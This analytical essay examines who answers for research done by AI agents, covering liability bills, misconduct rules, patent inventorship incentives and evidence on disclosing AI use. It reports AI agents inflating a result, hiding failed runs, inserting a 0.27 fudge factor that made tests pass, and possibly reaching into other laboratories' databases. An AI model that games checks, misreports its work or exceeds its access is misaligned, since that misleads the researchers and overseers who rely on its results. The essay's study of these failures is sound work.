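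Several members of Congress have proposed laws on liability for harm done by AI. At a Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley called for new AI regulation, against the position of the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

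The draft SAFE AI Act is more relevant to the damaged database because it is not limited to hacking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability would depend largely on whose intention counts. If the employee had told the agent to get the data by any means necessary, the developer would argue that the user intended the agent's actions.

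In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Penalties go to the government, so the laboratory would have to rely on the draft's liability provision for compensation. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

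A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, addresses the division of blame more directly. The developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party had altered it substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, in proportion to what each contributed to the harm. The bill would also void contracts in which a frontier developer shifts its liability onto another business. That would protect the small drug company, which might otherwise have accepted the liability when it agreed to the agent's terms of use. The institute's companion bill would remove the need to prove negligence or a defect, but only for catastrophic harm.

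These proposals do little to help a laboratory that spends two years following up the inflated GM2A result. The laboratory has lost money by relying on a false paper, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties are strangers.

### What nobody has to answer for

| Meaning of responsibility | Main duties | Who owes them | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
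| Holding the rights | Oath, candour and an adequate description | Inventors and applicants | The invention's safety, and false data that nobody knew were false |
| Vouching for the result | Accountability as an author, and the misconduct rules | Authors and researchers | Punishment for an agent's false results when the author was honest and not reckless |
| Paying for harm | Negligence and product liability | User, employer, seller or developer | Accidents without provable fault or defect, and most money lost by relying on false results |
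| Being able to supervise | No general duty | Named people in a few regulated fields | Most research by agents |

Clinical trials are one of those regulated fields. Before an American drug trial starts, the investigator signs a form promising to conduct the study personally or supervise it. At that point, the investigator can still arrange proper supervision or refuse to take part. Nobody has to make a similar promise before an AI agent designs a drug molecule.

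An agent's faults are also harder to trace across projects than a person's. If a doctoral student fabricates data, the university can check the student's other papers. But an agent that tends to hide failed runs may have done so for thousands of unconnected users, and a journal that retracts the GM2A paper has no list of them. The developer may have one, but it is not an author, and the misconduct rules do not require it to warn those users.

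### Naming a person for each contribution

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* proposes naming a human verifier for each AI contribution. The proposal is based on the idea that scientists accept imperfect explanations from one another partly because they can question the person who gives them and punish dishonesty. An agent's answers may not reflect how it reached the result, and nobody can punish the agent if they don't.

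Ye proposes a narrower approach in which institutions would identify the most important decisions, and someone would have to be able to explain the reasoning behind each one, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. This would not require a complete record of every prompt. For the GM2A paper, these decisions might include concluding that the binding signal is real and choosing which candidate to report.

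One objection is that people will be blamed for work they could not check. Courts have some experience with this because lawyers keep submitting citations invented by AI. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended a lawyer for six months after a federal appeals court had done the same. He had filed a brief containing AI hallucinations and made false statements to the court about his use of AI.

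Having another AI system check the work is not a reliable defence. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) describes a patent attorney who drafted a document with one AI tool and reviewed it with another, yet false citations still reached the court. The USPTO publicly reprimanded him in its first disciplinary order of this kind, according to *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026).

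A magistrate judge in a Delaware case took account of what each lawyer could have done. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute, but accepted responsibility for its errors. The case partly answers the objection, because the judge could find a breach without punishing everyone equally.

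Anyone can look up a legal citation in minutes, but an agent's research may take weeks to check. Suppose ten of the 10,000 entries in its log contain a serious fault. Someone who reads 100 entries at random has only about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. To have a 95 percent chance, they would need to read about 2,600. Making someone who read only 100 entries answerable for the whole log would mostly just provide a person to blame.

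Testing a claim is often easier than auditing the log. In the Epoch AI experiment, a few fresh runs of the final method, chosen in advance and all reported, would probably have exposed a gain that came from luck. A second laboratory could repeat the GM2A binding test with a control protein that should not bind. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* proposes full human review only for high-stakes claims, with automated checks and random samples for the rest.

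Naming someone is fair if they had the time, money and skill to do the check, and could have refused to sign. If an employer demands a signature by Friday on work that would take a month to verify, the employer should answer for the result as well. In the GM2A case, the employee could honestly sign for a repeated binding test that he had arranged and understood. If the name line for the protein's design were left blank, readers would at least know that nobody had checked it.

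## Whether the rules reward hiding AI contributions or supervising them

Most companies would print a name on the verifier's line of the GM2A paper rather than leave it blank, if they could. They would be more tempted to supply a name in a patent application, because a patent can't be granted unless a human is named.

### The applicant's choice

If the agent devised the binder, the company has three options. It can disclose this and get no patent, as happened to Thaler in Britain and at the European Patent Office after he told officials that DABUS had conceived the invention, though German judges were more lenient. It can name the employee who typed the instruction and not mention the agent. Or it can pay a chemist to take a real part in the design, so that there is a human inventor to name.

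Let *V* be the value of a valid patent and *r* the probability that a competitor shows in court that no human conceived the invention. *F* is the extra cost of losing in that way, such as legal fees and cancelled deals, and *c* is the cost of enough human involvement. A silent company keeps *V* with probability 1 − *r*, and otherwise loses the patent and pays *F*. On average it gets

(1 − *r*)*V* − *rF* = *V* − *r*(*V* + *F*).

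A company that pays for human involvement gets *V* − *c*, so it comes out ahead only if *c* is less than *r*(*V* + *F*).

If the patent is worth $10 million, *F* is $2 million and *r* is 2 percent, silence is worth $9.76 million on average, so human involvement pays only if it costs less than $240,000. A few weeks of a chemist's time would cost far less, but months of checking by a team might not.

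This assumes that hiring the chemist removes the legal risk entirely. If a court might still find her contribution too small, so that the risk falls only from 2 percent to 1 percent, her involvement is worth just $120,000 to the company.

### How often a patent reaches court

Litigation rates put a rough ceiling on *r*, because a competitor normally has to be in a lawsuit to expose the agent's role. *Enforcing Intellectual Property Rights* (Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2001) linked US suits from 1978 to 1999 to patent records and found 19.0 suits per thousand patents. The rate was 11.8 for chemical patents and between 25 and 35 for computers, biotechnology and health inventions other than drugs. The 13,625 suits involved only 9,345 patents, so the share of patents that ever reached court was lower, perhaps 13 per thousand.

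Recent figures are similar. Patexia counted 17,811 different patents in American suits between July 2020 and June 2025, or about 3,600 a year. IPWatchdog's *Too Many Patent Suits?* (2023) puts the number of active US patents at around 4 million. A patent's risk of being in a suit is therefore about 0.09 percent a year, or 1.8 percent over a full 20-year life. Plaintiffs filed 4,547 patent suits in 2025, a ten-year high according to Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026) reports 21.6 percent fewer filings in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

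These swings are small compared with the differences between patents. FindLaw's *What Are My Chances?* cites an older estimate, also by Lanjouw and Schankerman, that more than 25 percent of the most valuable drug and health patents end up in litigation.

| Basis for *r* | *r* | Involvement pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tried, all fields, over 20 years | 0.1% | $12,000 |
| Suits over chemical patents | 1.2% | $142,000 |
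| Suits in all fields | 1.9% | $228,000 |
| Suits over computer, biotechnology and non-drug health patents | 2.5–3.5% | $300,000–420,000 |
| Suits over the most valuable drug and health patents | 25% | $3 million |

*V* is $10 million and *F* is $2 million in every row of the table. The first row uses IPWatchdog's figure of about 200 trials a year.

The real *r* must be lower than the rates for suits, because a challenger also has to learn about the agent, prove what it did, and persuade a judge that reading an answer is not conception. If challengers did all three in one biotechnology suit out of ten, *r* would be about 0.3 percent and the chemist would have to cost less than $36,000.

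About 95 percent of patent suits settle, but a log that looks bad can still cost the owner money, because the competitor will offer less to settle. When a court or the patent office's appeal board rules on validity, owners lose about half the time. IPWatchdog's *Fallacy Dispelled* (2025) warns against applying that figure to other patents, because the disputes that reach a ruling are not typical.

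Cheaper challenges at the USPTO add little to *r*. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* counts 1,281 petitions to the appeal board and 726 requests for re-examination in 2025, but most of these procedures allow only arguments based on earlier patents and publications. Inventorship usually comes up as a defence when the owner sues, so an owner who knows a patent is weak can offer licences without ever suing.

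Drug companies are less able to avoid a dispute, because generic manufacturers challenge profitable patents, as they did with AZT. They also can't wait to see which molecule succeeds and then add a human inventor. Suppose one molecule in a hundred becomes a drug whose patent is worth $1 billion, and *r* for that patent is 2.5 percent. Ignoring *F*, the average loss is $250,000 per molecule. It would make sense to pay a chemist up to $250,000 for each one, even though 99 of the patents will turn out to be worthless.

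### Keeping the invention secret

The company could also keep the binder as a trade secret instead of patenting it. Trade secrets have no named inventor, so the company would not have to decide who conceived the binder or lie about it. If secrecy is worth *S*, a company that won't name a false inventor gets *S* instead of nothing. But a company makes more money by patenting the binder and staying silent about the AI's role unless *S* exceeds *V* − *r*(*V* + *F*), which is $9.76 million in the example.

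Secrecy is unlikely to be worth much for a protein sold as a medicine, because a competitor can buy a dose and work out the sequence, and trade secret law allows such reverse engineering. Secrecy is better suited to a manufacturing process that never leaves the factory. But the law also allows independent discovery, and another firm could give its own agent the same instruction next month. Agents therefore make secrecy attractive for inventions that competitors can't inspect, but they also shorten the time it is likely to work.

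Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and Patentability* says examiners may start to treat improvements made with standard AI tools as obvious. That would also make secrecy more attractive.

There is little evidence that companies are already making this switch. Claimants filed more than 1,500 federal trade secret suits in 2025, a record, according to LexisNexis' *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation*, but the article links recent cases to business practices, employees changing jobs and a federal statute. Court figures also don't include secrets that companies keep successfully.

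### What people lose by admitting AI use

Disclosing AI use can also make other people trust a person less. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona compared trust in people who disclosed AI use with trust in people who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that disclosure lowered trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in firms that disclosed AI in their advertisements fell by 18 percent, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20 percent.

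Trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, and participants who often used AI reacted the same way. The journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so hiding it is risky, as it is in patent law.

Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), tested an explanation for why disclosing AI use reduces trust. People who disclosed it seemed less typical, less committed to their work and less authentic, and this accounted for the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann point out that such a penalty falls on those who follow a disclosure rule, even if their work is just as good, and gives everyone else a reason to hide their AI use. The penalty may fade as AI becomes ordinary,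 but the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says this is unclear.

Some evidence suggests that disclosing AI use can also raise trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) cites an experiment in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written the text when they saw no statement about AI use, and seeing a statement raised their trust. Abstracts written entirely by AI still got the lowest ratings for quality and trust. The penalty for disclosure probably depends on how much the AI did and whether readers already suspected its use.

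These experiments apply only partly to patents, because an examiner's decision depends little on trust in the applicant. The experiment with investors is the closest, since a start-up has to raise money, but real investors in a drug company can hire lawyers and ask for data. For a patent applicant, the fear of losing the patent is a much stronger reason for staying silent about AI's contribution than a one-fifth drop in someone's trust.

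### Detected and declared AI use

The most direct measurements of undisclosed AI use come from scientific papers. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports a full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which 76, about 0.1 percent, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43 percent by the first quarter of 2025, but signs of AI in the text were then about 40 times as common as disclosures. Across 5,114 journals, AI-like writing grew equally fast whether or not the journal had an AI policy. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers were in journals with a policy, but about 70 percent of the journals had one, so this is little evidence that policies encourage disclosure.

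Two studies of medical journals found the same gap:

- Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in JAMA Network Open. It flagged 195, and only six of these (3.1 percent) disclosed AI help with writing.
- Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, detected AI text in 23 percent of the 11,959 abstracts submitted to ten cancer journals in 2024. Disclosure was compulsory, yet fewer than 25 percent of authors who used AI disclosed it, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

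Editors of the cancer journals rejected flagged manuscripts more often before review. This may reflect weaker papers more than a penalty for AI.

AI detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. The one that Wolfrath and colleagues used flagged up to 2.2 percent of articles in some months before ChatGPT existed, and it missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors admitted using AI. It also can't distinguish a sentence polished with AI, which many journals let authors leave undeclared, from an argument generated by AI.

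More recent figures are higher. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined 24 series of economics working papers and found that disclosure rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one paper in five by the autumn of 2026. Only about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed AI use, and only one in seven papers that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose. Most disclosures concerned code, data or analysis, which leave no trace in the writing. Comparing detected with declared AI writing therefore misses the kind of work a research agent does.

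Computer scientists disclose AI use even more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found AI statements in 40 percent of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference, and 64 percent of the submissions to ICLR 2026, which could reject papers for leaving one out. But a strict rule does not ensure that authors disclose what readers want to know. Authors mostly reported polishing text and editing code, whereas the 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed cared more about AI's part in research design. Authors also did not state that they took responsibility for the AI's work in 77 percent of the ICLR statements and 98 percent of the EMNLP statements.

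There is little direct evidence about patents. American patent applications have no question about AI, so there is no rate of declared AI use to compare with a detected rate, and a detector that found AI prose in an application would show only who drafted the text. Judging by the studies of papers, applicants with millions at stake would probably give few candid answers if they were simply asked to disclose AI use and there was little chance of anyone checking.

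### Why companies keep records anyway

Many patent lawyers see the rules as a reason to involve people more. Kim and Block (2026), in *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation*, imagine a laboratory platform that, on its own, proposes experiments, runs them and finds an enzyme mutation that raises activity twenty-fold. In their view, the danger to the patent is being unable to prove what a human invented, rather than the use of AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal* says that a company's own lawyers now have to judge where the AI's help ends and human conception begins. *Fortress Iron* gives patent lawyers more reason to worry, since an uncorrectable error in naming the inventors may invalidate the whole patent.

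A careful company would therefore have its chemist write a dated conception statement, describing her idea, before the agent runs. It would also keep her prompts, the candidates she rejected and her reasons, much as chemists have long kept laboratory notebooks. In the AZT case, a draft patent application written before the government's tests served the same purpose.

Records can matter even if nobody sues. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should price doubt about who contributed what as a separate risk. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a buyer asks for the records, finds none, and takes 10 percent off the price of a $10 million patent. The expected loss is $250,000, slightly more than the $240,000 at stake from litigation in the original example. Buyers are also more likely than courts to check the records.

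The model has so far left out another benefit of involving a chemist, which is that she may notice the binding signal is an artefact before the company spends money on a worthless drug. If *b* is the average saving from errors she catches, her involvement pays whenever *c* is less than *r*(*V* + *F*) + *b*. For a company about to start a clinical trial, *b* could easily be the largest term.

Scientists already check AI output without an incentive from patent law. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work.

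But a company with no human contribution to record has an incentive not to keep a full log. Such a log would help the chemist, but it would also show that the other employee typed only one line. American courts can punish a party for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but before then a company can usually delete old logs routinely.

### Proving an idea and catching an error

Keeping a record to prove that a human had an idea is different from supervising an agent to catch its mistakes. *Physics Is All You Need?* describes in unusual detail how a physicist supervised a coding agent over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it built software to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent solved ten of the 15 documented problems by checking its output against an established program. The physicist's remarks sped up the solution of two more, and the other three needed human judgement.

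Those three took up most of the project. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics, and errors ranged from 8 to 86 percent. A general request to reconsider the design didn't help. When the physicist named the missing physical effect, the agent rebuilt the code in one session and the errors fell to between 1 and 2 percent.

The agent then multiplied one term by 0.27. Every test passed, so a reviewer who looked only at the test results would have approved the software. But the number had no meaning in the theory, and it would have produced wrong predictions for a universe with different properties from the one tested. The written instructions already banned such fudge factors, but the agent did not recognise this as one. The physicist set the factor to zero to see what it was masking, asked what it stood for, and had it replaced with the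 correct formula 50 minutes after the agent introduced it.

The development log is public, so other people can see what went wrong and how the physicist and the agent fixed it. But it would be poor evidence of inventorship because it doesn't record who proposed each fix. For that, the paper relies on the physicist's memory, checked against the agent's review of the log. The full transcripts were gone by the time anyone wanted to audit them, though a session with another AI tool from the day before happened to confirm that the redesign was the physicist's idea. The evidence also comes from only one project, described by its own supervisor, and includes no example of the supervisor being wrong.

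Conversely, the chemist could write down which residues of GM2A the protein should touch, have a colleague witness the page, and never look at the binding data. Her note would be strong evidence that she had the idea, but it would not show that the protein binds or that the agent had stayed out of other laboratories' databases.

The employee could produce a weaker imitation in an hour by asking the agent for three candidates, rejecting two and writing down a reason, perhaps one that the agent suggested. If a court accepted this as human conception, the company would satisfy patent law with almost no effort and no supervision. Patent law rewards the least involvement that a judge will accept, and proper checking can take far more work. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of agents work on several scientific fields for a few weeks and estimate that they would need months to review the results.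 They say that a responsible person who cannot check a claim merely signs for it and does not act as a safeguard.

### What reforms would change

One proposal is to require disclosure and remove the penalty for it. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that research institutions should judge a result only by its quality and how thoroughly somebody has checked it, so that nobody gains by hiding how it was produced. Ye similarly wants people to be able to disclose AI's role without automatically losing credit. If patent law worked this way, a company could describe what the agent did and keep a valid patent, losing only some trust by being honest. But the legal threat that makes it worth hiring a chemist would also disappear, and the company would pay for her only if *b* were larger than *c*. A law that allowed patents on inventions conceived by AI would therefore need a separate requirement to check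 the result.

A separate, weaker right for AI-generated inventions, such as a patent with a shorter term, would leave more reason to involve people. An honest company would get the value of that right, *W*, instead of nothing. But with *r* at 2 percent, silence is worth $9.76 million, so companies would choose the new right only if it were worth nearly as much as a full patent. If it were worth half as much as a full patent, *r* would have to be above 41 percent for honesty to pay more than silence. Somebody would also have to decide which inventions belonged in the weaker category. Chang (2026) argues that modern AI systems mix human and machine contributions so thoroughly that rules based on tracing them fail.

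Random audits would raise *r* directly. In the example, *r* has to be at least about 4.2 percent for spending $500,000 on human involvement to be worthwhile. If lawsuits account for 2 percent, the USPTO would have to audit roughly another 2.2 percent of patents, or about 7,000 of the 325,445 it issued in 2022. This assumes that a failed audit costs the company as much as a lost lawsuit and that auditors always recognise a false inventor. If they recognised only half, they would need about 14,000 audits. Audits still seem more promising than waiting for competitors to sue, because they would reach patents that never get to court.

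Provenance records would make audits easier, and *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes that researchers document their AI use in more detail than a short statement allows. Voluntary records mainly help people whose records reflect well on them. Compulsory records would raise *r* for everyone else, but Ye warns that people may switch to private tools if their colleagues or employers treat a log as proof that they did less real work.

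| Reform | Chance of exposure (*r*) | Cost of involvement (*c*) | Cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure without penalty | No longer threatens the patent | Unchanged, but with no legal reason to pay it | Falls to a loss of trust |
| Separate right for AI-generated inventions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls from *V* to *V* − *W* |
| Random audits | Rises | Rises a little, because honest applicants must keep proof | Unchanged |
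| Compulsory provenance records | Rises if auditors or competitors can see them | Rises with the work of keeping them | May rise if readers hold the log against people |

### Rewritten machine output

Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that anyone can enforce a rule that requires proof of human contribution. A person can always put an agent's answer into their own words. In 2023 researchers proposed putting hidden statistical marks in AI text, and within months others showed that rewording removes them. Detectors also mislabel human writing as AI-generated, especially when the writer is using a second language. Scientific results are even harder to trace, because a theorem or a design has no wording to mark. The GM2A sequence is the same string of letters whether it came from a chemist or an agent, and the employee could copy it into a notebook under an earlier date.

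Some methods catch careless people. Ye describes how ICML, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to find reviews that appeared to break its ban on language models, then rejected hundreds of submissions. Patent litigation has stronger tools than a text detector. A competitor can demand the company's records, seek usage logs from the agent's developer, and question the employee, who may be less willing to lie under oath than on a form. But these tools work only after a lawsuit has begun, and they work worst against someone who planned the deception and used an agent that left no logs.

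The objection is strongest against rules that depend on where an idea came from. It is weaker against a test of whether the named person can explain and defend the result, which Gusev and Bernal Neira mention as an early proposal for authors. The employee might pass such a test by studying the agent's binder for a month and repeating the experiments, though he still would not be the inventor under a strict reading of conception.
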